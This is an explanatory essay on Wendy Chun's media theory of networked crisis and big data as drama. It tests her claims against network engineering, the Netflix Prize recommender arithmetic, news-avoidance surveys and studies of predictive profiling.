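# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's essays on crisis, big data and networked time

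## What are the two essays, and what were they responding to?

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun (born 1969) is a media theorist at Simon Fraser University in Canada who writes about digital networks and the habits and politics around them. In *Crisis, Crisis, Crisis, or Sovereignty and Networks* (2011), she argued that crisis is the normal condition of networked media. *Big Data as Drama* (2016) argues that companies and states record what users of those media do and compare them with one another, which turns the users into characters in stories that other people's actions help to write.

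Chun's training is unusual for a literary scholar. According to *Wendy Chun*, a profile from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre, she studied systems design engineering and English literature, and worked for almost two decades at Brown University, where she chaired the Department of Modern Culture and Media. Her doctorate, from Princeton, is in English literature (HKW, *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, 2025). Both essays date from her time at Brown, before she moved in 2018 to Simon Fraser University, where she founded the Digital Democracies Institute. Chun told Simon Fraser that she usually starts from a technical artefact and its default settings, because social prejudices are already embedded in them. This makes her work easier to check than a lot of media theory, because a technical claim, such as one about a network card, can be shown to be wrong.

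Three books frame the essays. In the introduction to the last of them, *Habitual New Media, or Updating to Remain (Close to) the Same* (2016), Chun describes them as a trilogy about how computers became a mass medium that would end mass media, by replacing a "we" with a YOU. (The capitals are hers. They mark a user whom networks address as an individual but know through comparison with others.)

*Control and Freedom* (2006) asks how people came to buy and sell a control technology as a technology of freedom. Chun argues that selling it this way reduced the meaning of freedom to little more than being in control. Chun (2009), a short summary also titled *Control and Freedom*, ties this to American politics after 2001, in which people felt free only as long as the gates around them held. *Programmed Visions* (2011) asks why computers became both the main tool and the favourite metaphor for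 understanding a complicated world. Chun looks for the answer in the idea of programmability, which presents operations that users cannot follow as rationally ordered. *Updating to Remain the Same* (2016) asks how media affect people once the media are no longer new and have become habits, and its formula for networked time is "Habit + Crisis = Update".

### The two arguments and where they appeared

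The crisis article was published in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* in late 2011. It starts from the apparent paradox that coded systems promising safety keep multiplying, and so do the crises that threaten it. Chun argues that the two depend on each other. Crises end up reinforcing the code, even though they seem to interrupt the programmed routine and require a decision in real time, and the cycle leaves people exhausted. The article became the second chapter of *Updating to Remain the Same*, with "Sovereignty and Networks" in the title changed to "The Temporality of Networks". This account is based on the article's published abstract and Chun's later statements of the argument.

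"Sovereignty" here is a term from political theory. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922) that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which normal law stops applying. Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher, argued in *State of Exception* (2003) that modern governments had made suspending the law an ordinary way of ruling. Chun uses the phrase "states of exception" in her abstract without naming either man. She shifts the deciding from the ruler to the user. In the introduction to the 2016 book, she writes that codes and crises together produce the illusion of a sovereign subject, someone whose word is already an act.

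*Big Data as Drama* has a more literary origin. It appeared in the summer 2016 issue of *ELH*, a journal of English literary history, and grew out of a conference on the word "medium" at the English Institute, a long-running meeting of literary scholars. The same issue includes *Medium* (2016), a five-page piece that presents the conference essays. Chun says her essay revisits themes from *Updating to Remain the Same*, which was then forthcoming. She argues that computers have changed what reading and writing are, so that people's mostly unconscious actions now count for more than their words, and the actions of others "like" them keep changing the plot. She does not think this makes people puppets. The essay ends with undocumented young immigrants in the United States who chose to reveal themselves publicly, and from their example she draws a politics that does not depend on hiding.

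### From cyberspace to real names

Both essays are written for readers who remember what people expected of the internet in the 1990s. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Cyberspace was the novelist William Gibson's word for an imagined world inside computer networks. Barlow applied it to the real internet, which had existed for decades. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He promised that anyone could enter this new place, whatever their race, wealth or birth, and speak there without fear of being forced into "silence or conformity".

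That last phrase drew on a long-standing complaint, from critics on the left and the right, that newspapers, radio and television sent everybody the same message and so produced a uniform public that listened and did not create. A medium in which everyone could write seemed to solve this. Chun lists other hopes for the internet: it would treat censorship as damage and route around it, anonymity would free users from the limits that others placed on their bodies, and frictionless markets would solve social problems. In the 2016 essay she calls Barlow's vision naive even for its own time, perhaps deliberately so. But she thinks that just pointing out that it was false is a poor response, because people acted on it. Edward Snowden, for example, said in the documentary *Citizenfour* that he became a whistle-blower because he loved that early internet.

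The anonymity did not last. In 2010 Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, said it was too dangerous to have no way of identifying people online, and in 2011 Randi Zuckerberg, Facebook's marketing director, said that for safety's sake anonymity "has to go away". Chun observes that both companies had another reason to want real names, since their data mining depended on reliable, authenticated records. There were other ways to civilise a forum, such as letting users build a reputation under a pseudonym, as the technology site Slashdot did. Chun also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who had argued in 2001 that security cannot produce trust, because trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to them. Nissenbaum also argued that security measures tend to look for danger among outsiders when it may come from established and powerful organisations.

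Chun concludes that real names failed at their stated purpose and that cyberbullying flourished along with online shopping. She gives no figures for this, and bullying could have grown simply because many more people were online. Her stronger point about real names is that a persistent identifier lets an analyst join what someone bought in one place to what they read in another. Without one, comparing people with others "like" them would be very hard.

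The 2016 essay responds to the Snowden disclosures, which came after the 2011 article. In June 2013 Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents on the agency's mass collection of communications data. Technology companies protested, but Chun finds their protests hollow. She argues that the NSA's data was valuable because companies had spent years pushing identifiers that follow users around, so states and corporations produced the surveillance jointly. In the book's introduction, she adds that the most alarming thing was that people treated the disclosures as new, when earlier whistle-blowers had already described back doors in email programs and the interception of traffic on the internet's main lines.

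### The "end of theory"

The 2016 essay also responds to a wave of excitement about data. IBM was then advertising that the world produced 2.5 quintillion bytes a day. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had claimed in "The End of Theory" that the flood of data "makes the scientific method obsolete". The reasoning was roughly that scientists form hypotheses and test them on samples because they cannot observe everything, so a company with records on nearly everyone can skip both and let software search for patterns. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor, and Kenneth Cukier, a journalist at *The Economist*, made a milder case in *Big Data* (2013), arguing that for many purposes it is enough to know which things occur together without first knowing why.

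Chun accepts that very large datasets pose interesting computational problems, but she complains that people who hype "big data" ignore those problems and in practice use the term for something narrower. They mean network analytics, the analysis of people through their links and similarities to other people. She also doubts that correlation has simply replaced causation, and notes that data enthusiasts like to cite David Hume without engaging much with him. Hume thought that causal belief itself came from habit, because the mind, after seeing two things together often enough, comes to expect one to follow the other.

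The book's introduction includes a better test of the claim than anything in the essay. In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used records from a long-running American heart study to map who was connected to whom. People directly tied to an obese person had a risk of obesity about 45% higher than in a random network. The increase was about 20% at two steps' distance and 10% at three, and the effect was gone by the fourth. Christakis and Fowler concluded that obesity spreads from person to person. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas then showed how hard it is to separate this spread from homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, because friends who share habits and surroundings also tend to gain weight together.

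So the correlation may be real even if the conclusion is wrong. That matters to anyone who wants to do something about obesity, but much less to an insurer who only wants to set a price. Chun makes this point when she asks who, apart from insurance companies, could use the finding. This seems a fair limit on Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's argument, since correlation is often enough for prediction but not for deciding what to change. Chun overreaches when she calls shared habits an "equally probable" explanation, because two explanations can fit the same data without being equally likely.

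### Do networks leak?

All of this rests on a technical observation that Chun has repeated since 2006. Networks cut data into packets, small chunks that each carry an address, and a program called a packet sniffer can display the packets that reach a computer. Chun used one to show that a machine goes on sending and receiving when nobody is touching it, and that most of this traffic amounts to "Can you read me?" messages between machines. She added that an Ethernet card, the part that connects a computer to a local network, routinely reads in every packet and then discards those addressed to others. In *NT8*, his notes on a talk she gave that year, Ivakhiv (2012) reports her conclusion that a "personal computer is an oxymoron". By the 2016 essay, the claim had become that "we all download each other's messages", although only some machines can decode them.

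This claim was almost literally true of early Ethernet. All the computers shared one cable, or a hub that copied every packet to every machine, and each card dropped the packets not addressed to it. Later networks mostly use switches, which learn which machine is connected to which socket and send a packet only there. *Ethernet capture setup*, a manual page for the widely used sniffer Wireshark, explains that a computer on a switched network will by default see only its own traffic and the messages meant for a group or for everyone, even with its address filter turned off. Chun noted in 2006 that a sniffer might pick up a great deal or very little, depending on whether the network used hubs or switches. The later, more quotable versions of the claim drop this qualification and were too broad for an ordinary office network in 2016.

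Wireless networks are a better fit, because a radio signal reaches every receiver in range. Google's Street View cars, for example, picked up fragments of people's Wi-Fi traffic as they drove past. But encryption has since reduced what a bystander can learn. According to Google's figures for its Chrome browser, encrypted connections rose from between 30% and 45% of page visits in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020. An eavesdropper who captures an encrypted packet cannot read its contents but can still see its size, its timing and some of its addressing. Researchers have used this kind of information to infer employees' search queries from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic.

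None of this weakens the argument about big data much, because that argument depends on users' exposure to the companies that store their data. One of Chun's examples is the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, which stores a reader's last page, notes and highlights and counts how many other people marked the same passage. Encryption protects those records in transit, but Amazon still receives them. Chun partly concedes this difference when she writes that communication requires the exchange of messages, while storing the traces "is another story".

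Chun's emphasis also changed over the decade. In 2006 she warned against the fantasy of a surveillance system that never loses anything. Computers crashed, disks became unreadable, and even the NSA admitted that it could not store and analyse everything. Ten years later she wrote about databases in which every click is kept and linked to other clicks. The way a network card works supports a modest version of her claim, that machines have to expose themselves to one another to connect. Companies and governments decide whether to keep what the machines expose, and for how long.

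## Why does Chun call crisis the normal condition of networks?

In her 2011 article, Chun examines why safety systems and crises increase together, a puzzle familiar to people who use virus scanners, passwords and automatic warnings. In the abstract, she calls crises the "raison d'être" of a safety-focused culture and says they are both the exception and the norm of new media, her term for networked digital media.

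Chun starts with the constant stream of messages that reaches every user. Most are forgettable, but a crisis interrupts the stream by marking one piece of information as invaluable for the moment. It also gives the user something to do right away, such as forwarding a warning or installing a patch. In *Habitual New Media, or Updating to Remain (Close to) the Same*, where she summarises the reworked version of the article, Chun calls this a taste of "real-time responsibility". Soon after the user meets one demand, another follows. Each response feels like a decision, but the endless series wears the user out.

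Chun summarized this argument in her 2012 talk, when an audience member asked how time fit into her picture of networks. According to Ivakhiv, who warned that his notes were inadequate, she described networks as "crisis-crisis-crisis", where each moment to decide delays the action it seemed to make possible. She had earlier mentioned an advertisement for Bing, which Microsoft sold as a "decision engine" that would cure search overload. Chun took this to mean letting Microsoft decide.

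A crisis on a network also has no clear end, because people encounter it at different times. The historian Benedict Anderson argued that reading the morning newspaper at the same time as thousands of strangers helped people imagine themselves as one nation. Network users, by contrast, respond to connected events in their own time. An emergency that one person dealt with on Monday is new to someone else on Thursday, who may share it again. Much of Chun's argument depends on this point about timing, which comes from her earlier work on computer memory.

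### Undead information

Chun (2008), in *The Enduring Ephemeral, or the Future Is a Memory*, objected to treating computer memory as storage, where things stay until someone retrieves them. Early computer memory worked by constant renewal. In a mercury delay line, a crystal turned electrical pulses into sound waves, which travelled slowly down a tube of mercury until the machine amplified and reshaped them at the far end. One tube could hold about a thousand bits. The Williams tube, a relative of the television tube, held each bit as a spot of electric charge that leaked away in about 0.2 seconds unless the machine renewed it. Engineers called this "regenerative memory" and later shortened the term to "memory".

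Chun concludes that digital information lasts only because something keeps refreshing it. This is true of a computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It fits hard disks and flash drives less well, since they can keep data for years without power. Over decades, though, her claim applies to them too, because disks fail and new machines cannot read old formats, so someone has to keep copying the data.

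Chun's claim that online content can keep coming back does not depend on the hardware. One example is a gossipy legal blog by "Article III Groupie", supposedly a woman. When its author revealed himself in *The New Yorker* as David Lat, a government lawyer in Newark, the site disappeared for a time, but copies survived in the Wayback Machine, which automatically saves web pages. Pages saved there often have gaps, because the originals only linked to images held elsewhere, and Chun describes them as neither quite dead nor quite alive. She also calls forwarded messages "undead", since they are old to the sender and new to the person who opens them. Because everything can come back like this, Chun writes, "response is demanded over and over again".

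If nobody can permanently delete an alarm, people may have to make a decision each time it reappears. But Chun also saw hope in this repetition. The French theorist Paul Virilio feared that the speed of electronic images was destroying people's control over their own reason. Chun answered that an image flashes up more than once, so people have more than one chance to respond.

### Code and the state of exception

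The 2011 article connects this to political theory by pairing code with Schmitt and Agamben's state of exception. Chun calls the two complementary, although a program applies its rule every time and a ruler who declares an emergency sets the rules aside. Her reason is that the sovereign subjects they help to produce "weld together norm with reality, word with action".

A law against speeding, for example, does not itself slow a car down. A police officer has to notice the driver, and a court may disagree with the officer about what the law requires. A limiter in the engine needs neither the officer nor the court, because the car cannot go faster. An emergency decree has a similar effect, because an official's order takes effect without the usual courts and procedures. Either way, people lose the chance to interpret, contest or break a rule before it takes effect. Users get a small version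 of the sovereign's power when they click a button and something happens at once, and Chun calls them sovereigns with a small *s*.

She also thinks this power is largely an illusion, and her 2008 essay has the better evidence for that. Source code, the text a programmer writes, does nothing until another program translates it into steps the machine can carry out. One line can turn into many steps, and some of the translated code never runs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to avoid "go to" statements, which make a program jump from one place to another, because they make it hard to see from the source code what the running program will do. Chun thinks this advice shows how much work it takes to make an instruction look identical to its result.

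Many security flaws also come from the gap between what programmers write and what machines do. This partly explains the safety puzzle, because adding code, including safety code, adds flaws and therefore alarms. Chun makes the stronger claim that the alarms help to keep the coded systems in place. Her best example is the security update.

### "Habit + Crisis = Update"

When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker releases a fix, and users have to install it quickly to stay safe. The same download can bring other changes, including new ways to collect data. This is why Chun calls hackers software companies' "best friends" in *Habitual New Media*, where she writes that users regularly download "the latest corporate spyware" to avoid potential flaws. After the update, the user has nearly the same machine and still needs the company for the next fix. Once the company stops releasing updates,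 the program becomes hard to use.

"Spyware" is an unfair name for most security updates, which repair real flaws. In May 2017, WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier for the versions it still supported, so people who had put off that update were worse off. But the case also supports Chun. The attackers used a tool developed by the NSA, so an agency charged with national security had helped to create the danger. Owners of the outdated Windows XP also had to wait for Microsoft to make an exception and patch it.

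Chun's other example is the virus warning. According to Ivakhiv's notes on the 2012 talk, she claimed that such warnings spread more effectively than viruses. A virus usually has to exploit a flaw or trick a user, while a warning spreads because people care about their friends and can easily forward it. In 2002, a hoax email told people to delete a harmless Windows file called jdbgmgr.exe and to alert everyone in their address books. Those who complied damaged their own systems and passed the bad advice on. Ivakhiv recorded no figures for Chun's comparison, and I would not treat it as a general rule, because some viruses mail themselves to every contact. A safer claim is that people can spread a danger by trying to protect each other from it.

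Forwarding a warning is also a habit, and habit is the other half of Chun's formula. She draws on the psychologist Wendy Wood, who found that habits begin as ways to reach a goal and then run automatically whenever the surroundings cue them. Changing the surroundings is therefore a good way to break habits, and supermarkets rearrange their shelves so that regular customers notice new products. Technology companies have the same problem, because they need people to open an app without thinking, but people completely settled in their habits will ignore whatever is new. A crisis unsettles the old habit, and the update replaces it with a slightly different one.

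Chun thinks this constant disturbance has turned habit into something like addiction. She contrasts the nineteenth-century philosopher Félix Ravaisson, who thought habit made people freer, with Charles Duhigg, a popular writer on habit. In Ravaisson's example, pity for one person takes effort at first and grows into an easy, general charity. Duhigg describes a loop in which a cue sets off a craving for a reward, and one of his main examples is alcoholism. The contrast is suggestive, but it is between two theories of habit. To show that habits themselves have changed, Chun would need evidence about how people behaved at different times.

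The formula also reverses the familiar view, expressed by the economist Milton Friedman, that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. Chun agrees that crises are central to breaking habits, but argues that they block change once they become ordinary. She borrows the theorist Lauren Berlant's word "impasse" to describe a present full of strong feeling in which nothing changes. Although the formula is an aphorism and can't be used to calculate anything, it would fail wherever a crisis led users to abandon a service for good or forced a company to change how it worked.

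### Exhausting exhaustion

In the 2011 abstract, Chun calls for a way to "exhaust exhaustion" and to recover "the undecidable potential of our decisions" through constant care. Many readers will associate "undecidable" with the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued in "Force of Law" that someone who merely applies a rule is calculating, as a program could. For Derrida, a real decision begins when people know the rules but must still take responsibility because the rules do not settle the case. Chun made a similar point in the 2012 talk, drawing on another French philosopher, Jean-Luc Nancy, to describe freedom as having to act and respond without knowing how. By this standard, choosing between two buttons on an urgent alert is hardly a decision, since someone else has already fixed the options.

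Constant care is easiest to understand through the 2008 essay. If information survives only because people and machines keep renewing it, people can ask what deserves renewal and renew it before a crisis. Chun's remarks on the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15 suggest what this might mean in practice. Chun wants to ask about the crumbling medical systems that let the virus spread, and about the lasting effects of colonialism and civil war. Popular accounts of epidemics focus instead on finding a "Patient Zero" and tracing the virus along global networks.

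Constant care could be as tiring as constant crisis, since somebody has to do the maintenance, and the abstract doesn't specify who. For the 2016 book, Chun changed the chapter's ending to emphasize the plasticity of habits and memory, meaning that people can reshape them. This ending is easier to defend, since people do learn and change habits, but it is also vaguer.

### Is crisis a condition or a judgement?

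The anthropologist Janet Roitman's 2012 essay *Crisis* raises a problem for any theory of this kind. The word "crisis" comes from a Greek verb meaning to separate, decide or judge. In Hippocratic medicine it was the turning point of a disease, when the patient's life was at stake and someone had to make an irrevocable decision. Roitman therefore asks whether "enduring crisis" is an oxymoron. Her main argument is that people judge that there is a crisis by comparing the situation with some idea of what is normal, rather than observing it as they might observe a fever, and that this judgement then organises the story they tell.

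Roitman's example is the American mortgage crisis. Lenders had treated household debt as an asset until banks and the government decided to call the situation a crisis. The same debt was then "toxic", and people asked what had gone wrong. Some blamed capitalism as a system and others blamed greedy speculators. She thinks both answers drew attention away from the accounting and underwriting practices that had made the debt tradable. She wants to know which questions the label "crisis" allows people to ask and which it shuts out, though she does not deny that there are real crises.

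Chun can accept much of this. Her crises already depend on labels, because an alert interrupts people only once someone has labelled it urgent. The oxymoron is not much of a problem either, since the norm she describes is a long series of short interruptions. Roitman's question about the label also improves Chun's account of security updates, where the company that announces a "critical" flaw usually supplies the repair too.

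The claim that crisis is *the* norm of networks is harder to defend, because it depends on a comparison. Chun cites the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's observation that the medium people use to organise protests also carries countless pictures of cats. Someone could write the history of networks as a history of boredom, and Chun herself describes users as bored and anxious at once. To show that networks made crisis normal, she would have to compare them with earlier media, and rolling television news also covered many emergencies.

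### Are people exhausted?

The best available evidence on exhaustion concerns news, only part of what Chun has in mind. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), a podcast about the institute's annual survey, its lead author, Jim Egan, reported that 42% of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017 but little changed in the past year. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, adds that the survey covered nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets and found avoidance of 50% in the UK and 45% in the US.

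The latest figures on why people avoid news come from the year before. Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*, lists the effect on mood (39%), the amount of news (31%), too much coverage of war (30%) and too much politics (29%). These are almost certainly shares of the people who avoid news, not of everyone surveyed. An older but more direct measure comes from the 2024 survey, in which Press Gazette reported that 39% of all respondents felt "worn out" by the amount of news, up from 28% in an earlier round.

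This looks like the exhaustion Chun described, and Egan writes in the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) that round-the-clock updates risk "creating a sense of overload" for some people. But the most common reason for avoiding news was mood, and a war can depress people however they hear about it. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025) also separates consistent avoiders, who typically have little interest in news, from selective avoiders, who want to protect themselves from overload and are the only group that resembles Chun's exhausted user.

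Age differences are a further problem for Chun's argument. If networks were the main cause of exhaustion, the people who rely on them most should avoid news the most. In the 2026 survey, 52% of the youngest adults got their news mainly from social media and video networks, while people over 55 preferred television. Yet Press Gazette reported that in the UK in 2024, people aged 18 to 24 avoided news at almost the same rate (43%) as those aged 55 and over (44%). The gap between women (52%) and men (41%) was much larger. These figures cover only one country, and avoidance is only a rough proxy for exhaustion, but networks alone do not seem to explain it.

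Some people may also have got used to the alarms and stopped caring. Chun asks in the 2016 book when repeated contact dulls people and when it makes them more sensitive, but the surveys don't provide an answer. Tobitt reports that the share of people who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% to just under 46% in five years, which could reflect either boredom or fatigue. Over the same period, use of television and news sites for news fell sharply, while use of social and video platforms for news hardly changed. People seem to be turning away from the news more than from the networks, roughly as one would expect from Chun's formula.

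## What does it mean to call big data a drama?

Phones, shops and streaming services record what people do. In *Big Data as Drama*, Chun argues that these records turn people into characters. A character in a novel does not control what her actions mean, because a later chapter can change it. In Chun's account, other people's actions work like those later chapters. When people judged to be "like" a user do something new, a company can reinterpret the user's past and revise what it expects next. This is why she describes big data as a universe of "endless prequels and sequels".

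One of Chun's examples is the American retailer Target, which estimated whether a customer was pregnant from purchases such as vitamin supplements and unscented lotion. A woman who bought the lotion had said nothing about a pregnancy, but her purchase was a clue because pregnant women had bought the same things. This is roughly what Chun means when she claims that actions now count for more than words.

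The word "you" suits the arrangement because in English it can mean one person or many. Linguists call it a shifter, a word whose reference depends on who is speaking and to whom. *Habitual New Media* reproduces the *Time* magazine cover that named "You" Person of the Year, which every reader could take as a personal compliment. Facebook likewise asks each user "What's on your mind?" and uses everyone else's answers to interpret the reply. Unlike members of a "we", who usually know that they belong to it, users rarely know which strangers a company has compared them with.

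### The reader turned inside out

Chun arrives at this idea through theories of reading. In *The Novel and the Police* (1988), the critic D. A. Miller argued that however much readers identify with Dickens's characters, they differ fundamentally from them, because readers read in private and can see into the characters without being seen themselves. Chun thinks the Kindle has ended this difference, partly because it makes it easy to track how long someone spends on each page. "A computer reads by writing elsewhere", she says, so reading leaves a record on a machine that the reader does not control.

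The reversal is less complete than she suggests. Dickens's narrator knows what a character feels, while Amazon may know only that a reader spent four minutes on page 90. The reader could have been crying or answering the door. A company can only guess which, for example by comparing that reader with others.

Critics once hoped that active readers would be harder to manage. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall described a television viewer who hears "national interest" in a debate about wages and understands "class interest". Hall thought such a reading could lead to political change because the broadcaster did not expect it. Chun replies that an unexpected response is now useful data. Engineers improve a predictive program by comparing its predictions with what people do, so a surprising reaction helps correct the next prediction.

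### How a dislike becomes a recommendation

Her main example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released more than 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. About 99% of the possible ratings were missing, because most people rate only a few films.

*The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the winning entry. The first step is a baseline that ignores a customer's particular tastes. Suppose the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a customer, Joe, rates films 0.3 below average. His baseline for *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Getting this step right matters a great deal. One of Koren's more elaborate baselines predicted ratings better than Netflix's existing system,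 even though it used no information about which kinds of film anyone liked.

The next step accounts for Joe's taste by using his residuals, the differences between the ratings he gave other films and his baselines for them. In a simple example from Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman's *Mining of Massive Datasets*, Joe's predicted rating for *The Sixth Sense* falls from 4 stars to 3.8 because he disliked *Signs*, a related film.

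An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user's baseline for a new film is 3.6, and she has already rated two others. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the new film, meaning that people who like one tend to like the other, and she gave it 1.0 star more than her baseline. The second has a similarity of −0.5, so people who like it tend to dislike the new film, and she gave it 0.6 stars less than her baseline. The correction multiplies each residual by its similarity, adds the results and divides by the total size of the similarities:

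(0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × (−0.6)) / (0.8 + 0.5) = 1.1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.85

The prediction is therefore about 4.45 stars. The user's dislike of the second film raises the prediction for the new one, contributing 0.3 of the 1.1 on the top line. This is what Chun means when she writes that strong dislikes matter as much as strong likes, and that the system depends on where people deviate from the norm.

Not every system used opposed films this way. Bell and Koren (2007), in *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, got slightly better results by keeping every weight at zero or above. A dislike could then only lower the predictions for similar films, as with *Signs*.

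One feature of Koren's later model supports Chun better than anything she mentions. Alongside the weights based on scores, the model has a second set that ignores the scores and counts only which films a person rated. Koren reports that using both sets helped greatly. The act of choosing to rate a film was informative, whatever the person said about the film through the score.

### Who are the neighbours?

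Chun says the winning algorithm created "neighborhoods" that segregated film users with people like them. She calls this "redlining on an entirely different level". In redlining, American lenders refused mortgages in districts they had marked as risky, often because Black families lived there.

The technical papers mostly describe methods that compare films rather than people. Bell and Koren explain that neighbours can be either. The earliest systems found people with similar ratings and averaged their opinions. On the Netflix data, however, neighbouring films consistently gave more accurate predictions, and the calculation was faster because there were far fewer films than customers. Koren's neighbourhood model for the final prize also works with pairs of films. Chun's description does fit one predictor, based on 100 neighbouring users, among the hundreds that the winning team combined.

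The film-based models don't sort users into groups. They base each prediction on similar films the user has rated, so the same person can have horror films as neighbours for one prediction and musicals for another. Chun is still right that strangers help to write a user's part, because the similarity of two films depends on the ratings of people who have seen both. The stakes are also much lower than in redlining, which kept families from buying homes, while a bad film prediction leads someone to a film they dislike. Her comparison would be stronger for a lender or insurer that used such methods to turn people away.

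Chun's account of what Netflix did next is about half right. She says the company did not deploy the winning algorithm in full and instead used principal component analysis, which summarises many variables along a few axes. She thinks streaming made this simplification possible by providing much more data. Amatriain, writing from inside Netflix in *Big & Personal* (2013), confirms that the company did not adopt the full winning blend. It was already using two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. One was matrix factorization, which describes each film and each viewer with a short list of numbers and is closely related to principal component analysis. The other, which Chun leaves out, was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network.

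The reasons were also more ordinary than the one Chun gives. According to Amatriain, the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort, and Netflix had moved on from predicting star ratings. It was also using what people played, searched for and scrolled past, as Chun says. Amatriain adds that Netflix aimed for diversity as well as accuracy, partly because "you" meant everyone in the household, which makes Chun's plural YOU literally true. This counts somewhat against her complaint that such algorithms never try to broaden anyone's view, although catering to a whole family broadens it only modestly.

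Netflix has since tested a very different method, *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026). It turns each member's viewing history into text, which a language model uses to rank the whole catalogue. The text describes long plays and thumbs-up in detail and leaves out very short plays. In a large trial with real members, this model did better than the existing ranker. Chun wrote in 2016 that systems like Netflix's devalue language. The new method uses language again, but Netflix writes the text to describe what the viewer did.

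### Drama or profiling?

"Drama" describes all this better than "profiling", the word most people would use, because a prediction about a user can change when only other people have acted. A profile sounds like a file that changes when its subject does something. In the invented example, suppose that other people's later ratings show that the second film goes well with the new one after all, so that its similarity changes from −0.5 to 0.5. The user's old dislike now counts against the new film, and her predicted rating falls from 4.45 to about 3.98, although she has done nothing in the meantime. Such a large reversal would be unusual, but small revisions of this kind are normal whenever engineers retrain a model.

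The drama metaphor is worse at assigning responsibility. A play has a writer, while Netflix's engineers decide what to measure and what counts as success without planning a story for any particular viewer. Chun says that corporations and states produce the drama together, which makes it hard to know whom to blame when something goes wrong. The term "profiling" leads more directly to the questions a regulator would ask, such as who holds the data and whether the person profiled may see it.

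### Can anyone stay silent?

If strangers can change a user's part, keeping quiet may not help. The French theorist Jean Baudrillard saw silence as the great strength of the masses. In his view, the public absorbed the constant questions of pollsters and politicians like a black hole and gave nothing back. Since nobody can claim to represent people who refuse to answer, he called silence "an absolute weapon". Chun disagrees with much of this, noting that a crowd watching football is hardly silent. Her main objection is that the weapon no longer works, because "your silence is constantly betrayed by people like you".

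Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, tested something close to this. They collected about 30.9 million tweets from 927 Twitter users and the 15 contacts each user mentioned most. At each word in a user's posts, they measured how long a run of words had already appeared in earlier posts, either the user's own or the contacts'. Longer matches mean more predictable writing, so they used the match lengths to calculate the highest share of next words that an ideal program could guess.

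The users' own posts gave an average accuracy ceiling of about 53%, and posts from eight or nine contacts alone gave about the same. Bagrow and colleagues estimated that with many more contacts the ceiling would level off at about 61%, or 64% with the user's own posts included. Contacts alone would therefore provide about 95% of the achievable accuracy. The researchers concluded that a platform could in principle profile someone who had left it or never joined.

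The 95% figure overstates how much friends revealed. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with random users, or the contacts' tweets with random ones from the same hour, the ceiling on guessing a user's words still levelled off at 51.2%, because people use the same common phrases and react to the same news. That is 80% of the best possible result, and real contacts added about ten percentage points. All the users had also tweeted over a period of at least a year, and the researchers identified their contacts by looking at whom they mentioned. Someone who never joined leaves no such list, although a platform might piece one together from other people's address books. Even guessing a person's words as accurately as the ceiling allows would fall short of knowing their secrets.

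More recent work is about language models, which make such guesses easy. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, describes a craze from April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT photos of dim bars and street corners, and it often worked out where the photos were taken. Such a photo could also reveal the location of a friend who had posted nothing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) comes closer to Baudrillard's silent viewer. It shows that ordinary language models can infer private attributes from the advertisements a platform chooses for someone, even if that person writes nothing.

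These advertisements don't show what friends reveal, so they do not replicate Bagrow and colleagues' result. Chun argues that silence fails because networks constantly record people and compare them with others. The evidence for constant recording is strong for people who use the service. For people who stay off it entirely, her claim is plausible but not well tested.

### Coming out together

Chun asks for public rights instead of privacy that amounts to "a form of house arrest". These rights would protect people while they are exposed, but she does not list them. Her model is a series of YouTube videos by young undocumented immigrants who supported the DREAM Act, a bill that would have given legal residence to people "of good moral character" who had entered the United States before the age of 16.

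Chun dates the videos to 5 April 2013 in her text but to 5 April 2011 in her notes. The earlier date must be right, because one of the speakers, Maria Marroquin, says she graduated "last year in 2010". Marroquin was born in Lima and came to the United States at 13. She needed five years to finish a two-year degree, because Pennsylvania made undocumented students pay international fees without financial aid. She begins with her name and status, then tells viewers that if they are watching, she has been arrested. Other speakers follow nearly the same script and wear matching T-shirts.

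The political theorist Cristina Beltrán, on whom Chun relies here, traces these tactics to gay and lesbian activists who came out publicly. She argues that for undocumented people, private life meant secrecy, exploitation and fear, so they lost less by giving it up than it might seem. Chun is most interested in the repetition. These activists chose the likeness that connected them and used it to say "we", unlike users whom companies group by likenesses they never chose. Each video keeps its own story alongside the others, which for Chun makes them different from a single viral message.

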